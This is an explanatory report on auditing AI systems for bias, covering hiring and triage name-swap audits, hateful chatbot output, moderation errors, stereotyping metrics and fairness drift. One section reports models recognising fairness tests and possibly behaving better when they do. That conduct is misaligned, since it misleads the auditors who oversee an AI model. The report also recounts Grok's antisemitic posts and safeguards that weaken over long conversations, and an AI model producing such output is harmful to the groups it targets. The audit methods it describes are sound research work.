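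The order of the list had an effect comparable to that of the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the estimates are too uncertain to show which is larger. An auditor who always lists the white candidate first would mistake the effect of position for racial bias, so she should rotate the order. Position can also cause real disparities, because an employer who lists applicants alphabetically could give an advantage to groups whose surnames tend to come early.

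Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a check that more auditors should run. They added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to see whether their method could detect bias at all. When they added a disparity of 0.50, the method recovered 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

### Why recent audits disagree

Other audits from 2026 did find bias in hiring. Besides GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues tested 13 later models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a suitable salary for each of 2,484 résumés:

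| Audit | Decision | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to phone a candidate | Name | GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Nine of 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases | Every model gave men higher salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. |
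| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending and triage | Name | No difference survived correction. |
| Young and Matthews | Pain rating and treatment | Name, or stated race and sex | No difference survived correction across the whole study. |

Some of these results are compatible, because Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect a gap of half a percentage point, which the pain audit would have missed. The audits also used different models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in their study, so their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

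The descriptions of the candidates explain part of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive". They used 300 of the résumés to test the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Real references often describe men and women differently, so the full gap may be realistic, but it doesn't measure only how the models respond to a candidate's sex.

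The result of a bias test also depends on the task. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias in occupations, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were most biased. When a test forced models to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women. When models wrote freely about people in various jobs, they still followed stereotypes. A model can therefore favour women in hiring and still portray surgeons as men, so one test score can't establish that it is fairer than another model.

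Results in emergency triage are also mixed. In an earlier audit, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The lower figure is well within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured on other models, so auditors would need to measure the noise floor of the same system before calling it bias.

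A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave models 1,000 emergency cases with 31 social labels, and found systematic differences between labels in urgency, scans and mental health referrals. Another triage audit, by Jarrett and colleagues, found harmful changes when the notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when the patient's race, language or insurance was changed. An auditor who varied only race and sex would have missed that harm.

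Together, the hiring audits suggest that recent models seldom penalise Black-sounding names in simple yes-or-no decisions, and that some slightly favour them. The audits don't support the same conclusion about salaries, written descriptions or other cues.

### When a model recognises the test

Four applications that are identical except for the names look like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked such applicants equally every time. When they showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the requests were for, the models described 89% as tests of fairness or bias.

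A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, and the audit would then understate its bias. But the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may have done so because the qualifications were the same, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from test recognition.

To disguise the test, the researchers put applicants of differing quality in each list. Across many lists, each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position, so the researchers could still estimate the effect of race. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests, and none of those that contained a single application.

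The wording of the follow-up question also affects how often models seem to recognise a test. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as a multiple-choice answer, models chose it for 74% of disguised lists that contained no comparison between groups. Open questions are less likely to produce these false positives, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

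### From the test to real use

Most of these audits send a short prompt directly to a model and require a one-word or numerical answer, so they don't test the rest of the deployed system. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

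Invented text is a smaller concern if the auditor writes it well. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped names in real and generated sentences and found very similar biases with both. However, the names were those of politicians, political parties, companies and news sources, so the result may not hold for job applicants or patients.

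The answer format can also be unrealistic. *AgentFairBench* asks models whether to escalate a patient's case, yes or no, but acknowledges that triage staff don't make that decision. Experts agreed on the right answer in only 67% of the triage cases, compared with 88% in hiring. When experts disagree, it can be hard to tell which of two different answers is the mistake.

An auditor with the deployer's cooperation can avoid much of this by sending matched applications through the complete working system and keeping the test records from reaching real recruiters. She should use the employer's instructions and cutoff, and base the test applications on real ones with identifying details removed. She can then compare the results with the decision logs. If the logs show a gap between groups that the matched test doesn't reproduce, the cause may be a difference in who applies, or how the system treats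 something she held constant, such as career breaks.

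## Auditing for hateful output and the marginalisation of groups

Besides making unequal decisions, AI systems can demean or silence a group. A chatbot may repeat conspiracy theories about Jews, a forum's filter may delete gay users' posts, and a story generator may make every nurse a woman.

An auditor should test separately for hateful output, for errors in moderation, and for stereotyping or omission, because fixing one problem can make another worse. A developer who blocks all text containing the word "gay" will stop some abuse, but will also delete harmless posts by gay users and remove gay people from the stories the system writes.

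### Whether a chatbot writes or encourages hate

To test for hateful output, an auditor writes prompts that a curious or prejudiced user might send, grades each answer on a fixed scale, and reports the share of answers above a chosen level. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots this way in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism.

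The prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts held ten-prompt conversations with each chatbot, posing as someone curious about extremist ideas, a committed believer, or a believer who wanted to act. Each conversation began with two set prompts, and the analysts improvised the rest. Both analysts scored all 1,800 answers on a scale from 1 (clearly rejecting the hateful idea) to 5 (endorsing or assisting harm).

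Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use, has a chatbot called Arya, which gave 162 high-risk answers out of 180. Among the nine mainstream chatbots, about one answer in 30 was high-risk. A more common failure was agreeing with the user without challenge. Nomi, a companion app that simulates a friend, did this in 48.9% of its answers and Gemini in 23.9%, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok ranged from 3.3% to 7.2%.

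The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues. But the analysts had instructions to press wherever they found a weakness, so the scores may have risen because the later prompts were harder.

Results for the different target groups are also hard to compare. The mainstream chatbots actively challenged 60.7% of the prompts about Jews, 56.2% of those about migrants and 49.0% of those about women, but the prompts differed in more than their target. A matched-input test would give a fairer comparison where the same accusation makes sense for more than one group.

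The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, set a more demanding test. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 exchanges from August to October 2025, including survey questions, conversations, document summaries and images. According to Gizmodo, the ADL scored models on whether they detected harmful or false theories and educated the user against them. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

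These scores don't measure how often a model produces hateful output. A model that accurately summarises an antisemitic document without comment scores badly even if it adds nothing hateful, and ADL found that models performed worst on summaries. Grok came last in ADL's ranking, yet Dukić and colleagues found that it answered 75.6% of prompts with a detailed refutation, the highest share of any chatbot they tested. ADL's scoring of summaries may be one reason for the difference, since Dukić and colleagues tested only conversations. They also used newer versions of several of the models. A school or company choosing a chatbot should give more weight to the audit whose tasks are more like its own.

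Neither audit has anti-Muslim hatred as a main category. A chatbot's good score on antisemitism doesn't show that it handles hatred of Muslims equally well.

### The Grok episode of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, deleted posts, apologised and blamed an update to the code that passes instructions to the model. The update was live for about 16 hours. The instructions were not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Some of those posts were extremist, and Grok matched their tone.

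According to xAI, the underlying model did not change. An auditor who had tested Grok a week earlier, or queried the model without X's instructions, might have found nothing wrong. Auditors need to test the public product with its current instructions, and repeat a short set of tests whenever those instructions change. The deployer also needs an alarm for sudden changes between tests.

An auditor can also vary the instructions to see how easily the safeguards fail. Dukić and colleagues set up the companion apps' characters to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", among other traits, but describe no such set-up for the general-purpose chatbots. Some of the extra risk they found in companion apps may therefore come from those traits. Running the same prompts with and without the traits would show how much of the risk they explain.

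### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 prompts and finds no hateful answers. If the true rate of hateful answers is $p$, the probability of getting 3,000 clean ones is:

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day would produce 10,000 hateful ones.

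When all $n$ answers are clean and $n$ is large, the upper limit is about $3/n$. The auditor needs 30,000 clean answers to lower it to 0.01%. If she divides 3,000 prompts equally among eight target groups, each group has 375, and the limit for each is 0.8%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but answers in the same conversation influence one another. Dukić and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama never actively encouraged extremism in 180 answers each. Treating those answers as independent gives an upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate. But each chatbot had only 18 conversations, and 18 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15% of conversations.

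The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. A rate measured with provocative prompts is probably higher than the rate in everyday use, but a kind of attack that the auditor didn't think of could produce hateful output more often.

### When software does the grading

People can't read millions of outputs, so auditors often use a detector, a classifier that flags text as hateful. Detectors make many mistakes when hate is rare. Suppose that 0.5% of a system's outputs are hateful, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs:

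| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,445 flags are right, or about 31%. An auditor who reported the share of flagged outputs as the rate of hate would give 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure. If she knows the detector's error rates, she can correct for them:

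$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of hate caught} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Her corrected estimate is (0.01445 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.5%. However, a small change in the detector's assumed error rate changes this estimate a lot. If she assumed the detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless outputs instead of 1%, her estimate would drop to about 0.28%.

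People therefore need to review a sample. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate what share are correct. Misses are harder to find, because only about one unflagged output in 2,000 is hateful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The auditor can sample more heavily from outputs that scored just below the cutoff, as long as she corrects for this when she estimates the total.

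A detector can also create a false disparity. Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's outputs about each of two groups are hateful, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs about the first group and 3% of those about the second. It would flag outputs about the second group at more than twice the rate of the first, so the chatbot would appear much more hateful towards the second group. Before using a detector, the auditor should measure its errors for each group separately.

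### What moderation services miss and wrongly flag

Websites use the same kind of detector to moderate what people post. An auditor takes posts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, runs them through the detector, and counts two kinds of error for each group. The detector may miss hateful posts, leaving the group exposed to abuse, or it may flag harmless posts by or about the group.

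In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The results below come from two of their four test sets, ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express hate indirectly, without slurs, alongside harmless ones. HateXplain contains short, blunt posts written by people.

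| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is doubtful. The study also gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, and since half of the test sentences were hateful, this implies that it missed about 54% of them. With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of the indirect hate. All five services also flagged at least two-fifths of the harmless HateXplain posts.

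The services relied heavily on words that name a group. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jews. It flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. They also ran a matched-input test, replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority. Substituting "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05.

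Training data probably explain much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that mentioned a minority group in neutral terms were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating the group's name as a sign of hate. It will then miss hate speech that doesn't mention a group by name, and it will flag people describing themselves.

These services return a score, and each website chooses the cutoff above which a post is removed or sent to a moderator. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed three-quarters of the hate at the cutoff the researchers used. A lower cutoff would have caught more. An auditor should use the cutoff of the website being audited and examine what happens to flagged posts, since deleting a post does more damage than asking a person to check it.

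Switching moderation services can change the rules a website enforces, even if its written policy stays the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same hateful statements about 125 groups, changing only the group's name. The average score for statements about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 on Mistral's. Across all seven systems, statements about groups defined by sexual orientation averaged 0.82, and those about groups defined by social class averaged 0.58.

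Each company sets its own scale, so a score of 0.5 from one may mean the same as 0.7 from another. Differences within a single system are better evidence of unequal protection, but they don't always indicate a fault. A website may reasonably protect people from attacks on their sexuality more strictly than from attacks on their hobbies or opinions.

### Quoting, reclaiming and expressing hate

An auditor needs test cases in which the same phrase appears as an attack, a quotation, a reply to an attack (counter-speech), and a reclaimed term. A woman who posts a threat she has received, to warn others, uses the same words as the man who sent it. Some gay people call themselves "queer" with pride, though the word is also used as an insult. The auditor should report the error rate for each use, because the overall rate could be low even for a filter that deletes every post in which a victim reports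 a threat.

In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers. They found that Perspective struggled with counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negated statements such as "I don't hate [group]". In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues had found that classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English as offensive. Annotators were less likely to call such posts offensive when they knew the writer's dialect, so part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data.

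These problems persisted in the commercial services. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the services' wrongful flags. Depending on the service, they classified 6% to 9% as counter-speech, up to 10% as reclaimed terms, and up to 27% as neutral mentions of a group.

A filter often has no information about who is speaking. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, such as one calling everyone in the group "great people". Other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. Either response could be right, because a slur in a compliment may be affectionate when a member of the group uses it and insulting when an outsider does.

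Telling the system about the speaker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that markers of a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's decision about whether a text was hateful, and did so more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models were more consistent. An auditor should test cases where the speaker's identity ought to matter and cases where it shouldn't, and count the mistakes in each.

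### Whose judgement counts

All these error rates depend on labels that people may dispute. When Hartmann and colleagues read the services' apparent mistakes, they judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the flags counted as wrongful were on posts that really were hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

Auditors usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

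$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Allowing for chance agreement is essential when hate is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark five of 100 answers as hateful, with no answer in common. They still agree on the other 90, but two people who each marked 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. The two researchers who coded the moderation errors had respectable kappas of about 0.6, although they left out the posts that either of them was unsure about.

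Audits often hide disagreement between annotators. Hartmann and colleagues based their overall results on two of their test sets only on sentences that all annotators had labelled the same way. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases, so the services probably make more mistakes in ordinary use than these results show. Dukić and colleagues discussed their disagreements and averaged the two scores in the fewer than 100 cases they couldn't resolve. Those scores were only one point apart, so the averages hide little. Averaging is more misleading when annotators disagree more widely, and publishing both scores would show the difference.

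People in the targeted group are often the first to recognise coded insults, so their judgement should carry particular weight. A simple majority vote can override it, because one Muslim annotator on a panel of five is outvoted whenever the other four disagree with her. The auditor should recruit several annotators from each targeted group and report their ratings separately from other annotators' ratings.

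But members of a group can disagree. ADL includes hostility to Zionism in its test of antisemitism, and Jews are divided about when such hostility is antisemitic. Annotators can't settle a political dispute like this by voting. ADL separates its "anti-Jewish" and "anti-Zionist" categories, so a reader who rejects one can still use the results for the other.

### Languages other than English

A model that recognises hate in English may not recognise it in another language. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the English and Persian answers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight prompts about antisemitism and the war in Iran. All four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. When Gemini was asked whether US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", its English answers called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly analysed national interests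 and strategy.

The Persian word is a common derogatory adjective, so it probably appears often in models' training data, with few objections to it. ADL distinguishes this difference in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. Some Persian answers discussed the war as hypothetical after it had begun, which is a factual error in any culture.

ADL describes the patterns without giving rates, so the study can't show how large the difference is. Its researchers used another Gemini model to translate the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. Translation can soften or lose an insult. The reported total of 800 answers is also puzzling, since asking four chatbots eight prompts ten times in two languages would produce 640.

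An auditor can avoid some of these problems by having native speakers write the prompts and grade the original answers. A translated English test set isn't enough, because it will leave out insults that exist only in the other language. The auditor also needs to measure a detector's error rates separately for each language.

### The free-expression objection

A defender of free expression could object that audits like these reward censorship. ADL gives a model credit for arguing against a theory, and Dukić and colleagues treat an answer that presents several viewpoints as weaker than a direct refutation. To score better, a developer could make a chatbot refuse difficult questions or lecture anyone who asks for the case against immigration. Governments and campaigners could also extend the definition of hate to cover opinions they dislike.

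The danger is real, and the moderation results show that much of the harm falls on minorities. The services wrongly flagged harmless posts about Black, gay, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as replies to abuse. This is a good reason to measure wrongful removals as carefully as missed hate. Chatbot auditors can do the same by including legitimate requests in the test, such as a historian's question about Nazi propaganda or a request for a satirical sketch or an argument for stricter borders, and reporting how often the chatbot refuses them.

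A website that finds a hateful post doesn't have to delete it, and can instead add a warning, stop recommending the post, or ask a person to decide. The objection that this is censorship is weaker when the AI system writes the material itself, because a chatbot that declines to write propaganda hasn't removed anything a person said.

Measuring both errors doesn't help with opinions that some people consider hateful and others consider ordinary politics, because people disagree about which answers are errors. The auditor should keep these cases out of the headline score and publish the prompts and definitions so that readers can judge for themselves.

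### Measuring stereotypes

A text can stereotype a group without containing a hateful word. To test for this, an auditor asks the system for many descriptions, stories or pictures of people and checks whether it portrays them differently depending on their group.

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked three models to write messages about energy and climate change for men, women and four age groups. Messages for men and young people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people emphasised warmth, care and tradition more. The differences grew when the prompt included a theme and a region, as a real campaign's prompt might.

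One of the study's measures is the odds ratio, which compares how heavily the messages for two groups use a word. Suppose "driven" accounts for 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. Adding 1 to each count, to avoid dividing by zero when a word never appears, gives:

$$\frac{26/476}{11/591} \approx 2.9$$

The odds of an adjective being "driven" are about three times as high in messages for men. (Islam uses the same numbers but reports 2.47, which appears to be an error.) An odds ratio can show that wording differs but not whether the difference does harm. The prompts asked for messages tailored to each group, so the models were bound to write differently for each, and somebody still has to judge whether the differences are useful or patronising.

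Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, tested a task that designers and marketers often give to language models. They asked 12 models to invent "diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. After removing duplicates, they had 10,000 profiles from each model. They used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each of the first four characteristics was associated with each of the last four:

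$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of profiles, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories for the two characteristics, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if the characteristics were unrelated. Suppose a model generates profiles of 100 women and 100 men, with 70 of the women and 30 of the men in caring jobs and everyone else in technical jobs. If gender and job type were unrelated, each of the four counts would be 50. Each is off by 20, so $\chi^2$ is 4 × (20² ÷ 50), or 32, and V is the square root of 32 ÷ 200, or 0.4.

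Cao and colleagues rescaled V to allow for the number of categories, so that a score above 1 counts as very high bias. For five OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, they found:

| Model | Average of all 16 associations | Gender and occupation | Ethnicity and occupation | Sexual orientation and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 | 0.995 | 1.132 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4 | 0.707 | 0.803 | 1.064 | 0.745 |
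| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.939 | 0.796 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.838 | 0.998 | 1.095 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5 | 0.950 | 1.066 | 1.368 | 1.160 |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose well above its starting point, so an auditor can't assume that a newer model stereotypes less. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes produced no statistically significant improvement in any of the 16 associations.

The four associations that involve names are the least reliable, because there are many names with few profiles each, and small samples can inflate V. But leaving them out doesn't change the pattern. The other 12 average 0.73 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-5.

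An auditor has to read the underlying counts to find out what a model associates with each group, because a model can score high without following familiar stereotypes. In the example above, V would still be 0.4 if the model gave most of the caring jobs to men. Earlier GPT models gave computing jobs to an average of 3.7% of the lesbian characters they invented, compared with 22% for GPT-5. That change runs against an old stereotype, but it could raise or lower V depending on the jobs the model gives everyone else.

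### Measuring omission

Cramér's V doesn't show whether a group is missing. A model that invented only ten lesbians among 10,000 people could score zero if their jobs were distributed like everyone else's. To measure omission, an auditor can divide the group's share of the people in the output by its share of a reference population. LinkedIn's skew measure uses the same kind of ratio.

Suppose that women appear in 10 of 200 generated pictures of surgeons, or 5%, and that 30% of surgeons are women. The ratio of women's share in the pictures to their share in the reference group is about 0.17 if the reference is the profession, and 0.1 if it is the whole population, half of which is women. A news site might want pictures that reflect the present workforce, while a children's book publisher might prefer an equal split. The auditor should ask the deployer to choose the reference before the results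 are available, and report the ratio for the other one as well.

Pictures are harder to audit because annotators have to guess each person's group from appearance. Many disabilities aren't visible, and annotators may disagree about ethnicity. The auditor should let them answer "unclear" and report how often they do. The auditor should also record what the people in the pictures are doing, since a generator could include many wheelchair users but show them all as patients.

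Test sets can leave groups out too. Hartmann and colleagues couldn't draw a reliable conclusion about disabled people because the template sentences for their word-swapping test contained no examples about them, and the other source had very few. The wording of a prompt can also hide an omission. Cao and colleagues asked for "diverse" profiles, which instructs a model to include people it might otherwise leave out. To find out whom a system omits by default, an auditor should ask for "20 user profiles" without mentioning diversity.

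## How bias changes after a system is deployed

Once a system is in use, the gaps between groups can grow, shrink or reverse, and its overall accuracy may not reveal the change. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) raised the problem of fairness drift in hospitals' AI tools and asked when a hospital should pause a tool because of it.

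### Changes in the people and in the world

Measured bias can change when the applicant population changes, even if the system treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. Suppose a résumé screener advances 60% of applicants with degrees and 30% of those without, and half of the men and half of the women have degrees. Both groups then have a selection rate of 45%. If the employer starts advertising more widely and the share of female applicants with degrees falls to 20%, women's selection rate drops to 36% and their impact ratio drops to 0.8 (36/45). An auditor would see the impact ratio fall while the selection rates for women with and without degrees stayed the same.

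Vanderbilt University Medical Center saw a similar effect in a model that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In a typical month of its first year, the model flagged about 19 patients for every true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying it to a much broader population, and the figure rose to 136. Among the types of patients the model originally covered, it was still about 22.

The outcome that a system predicts can also become more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens to an unchanged model in this case. If $p$ is the group's base rate, TPR the share of true cases that the model selects and FPR its false-positive rate, then:

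$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Take a hospital model that selects patients for preventive care. It works equally well for two groups until a disease becomes twice as common in group B:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| True cases selected | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
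| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Selected patients who are true cases | 67% | 67% | 84% |

Group A's impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.63, even though the model's rate of each kind of error stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with fixed cutoffs can't keep selection rates equal when base rates change, unless the two groups' base rates move in one particular proportion.

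This result assumes that the disease still looks the same in patients' records. If patients replace office visits, which the model counts, with phone calls, which it doesn't, the error rates will probably change too. So an auditor who sees selection rates change while error rates hold steady should suspect a change in base rates. If the error rates have also changed, she should check whether the model's inputs still mean what they used to.

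### Changes that the system causes

A lender finds out whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rates a group as risky and rejects most of its members, the lender collects little evidence to correct the mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) divides such feedback loops into five types, according to what the decisions affect: who enters the data, the people themselves, their recorded details, their outcomes, or the model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in online recommendations in which disadvantaged groups of users get progressively worse suggestions.

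A successful system can also distort the data collected after it is deployed. If a hospital treats the patients a model flags and they recover, their records make the warning signs look harmless. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that retraining on those records could remove a useful signal. An auditor might see a group's share of the training data shrink, or apparent false alarms rise after staff began acting on the warnings. To interpret either change, the auditor needs to know who received a loan or treatment and what happened to them.

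Users can change a system's outcomes even when the model stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes research on Airbnb's pricing algorithm, which narrowed the revenue gap between the white and Black hosts who used it. The gap among all hosts widened, however, because fewer Black hosts adopted it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives an example from ride-sharing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see of a request, researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted rides, but found it when they cancelled them. In cases like these, an auditor would see final outcomes change while the model's scores stayed steady.

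### Changes by the provider

Many deployers rent a language model from a provider, which can change it without asking them. Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the name but changes how it runs, for example its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts a different one behind the name. The changed instructions that led to Grok's antisemitic posts resemble version drift, since xAI said the underlying model was the same. Cao and colleagues found that stereotyping rebounded in newer GPT models, so a deployer that moves to a successor can end up with more stereotyping than before.

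*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several cases in which a model's behaviour changed after release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on some tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias on yes-or-no moral questions halved in seven weeks, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers could not identify the cause. None of these tests compared protected groups, but similar changes could affect the results of a bias test.

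An auditor who has kept the inputs from an earlier audit can run them through the current system. If the outputs match, apart from random variation between runs, the model probably hasn't changed, and she should look for changes in the applicants, the outcomes and the users. If the outputs differ by more than that, the provider or the deployer has changed something, perhaps by retraining the model on data that its own decisions shaped.

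### Surgical risk models

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured fairness drift in 1.74 million surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its predicted risks drifted from the actual rates among all patients.

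The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients. Updating the model helped both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The readmission model also lost accuracy, but its gap between Black and white patients stayed about the same.

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. In the 2013 test data, the models were already 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women, because they raised fewer false alarms about them. But two of the models also caught a smaller share of the complications that women had. Their share was about 14 points lower than men's for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would have missed this disadvantage.

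The pneumonia model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted risks match the actual rates, worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them also narrowed. Updating the model then improved its predictions more for men, which left a wider gap than in the original model. Reporting only the gap would have made the better version look worse, so auditors should also report each group's results.

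Updating returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its starting size for readmission, reduced its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The updates responded to performance among all patients, and 91% of the cases involved men, so a problem that affected only women could easily go unnoticed.

Davis and colleagues built these models for research, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, so the study doesn't show how a tool in daily use affected patients. They had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and white. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. The study is good evidence that gaps can move in several directions, but it doesn't show how often or how far they move in other hospitals.

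### A risk score for five million veterans

The VA also uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs (CAN), which scores more than five million veterans on their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

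Among veterans with the top 10% of scores, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in the first year studied, compared with 14.3% in the last. The false-positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but because the population was so large, 18,288 more people were wrongly flagged. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

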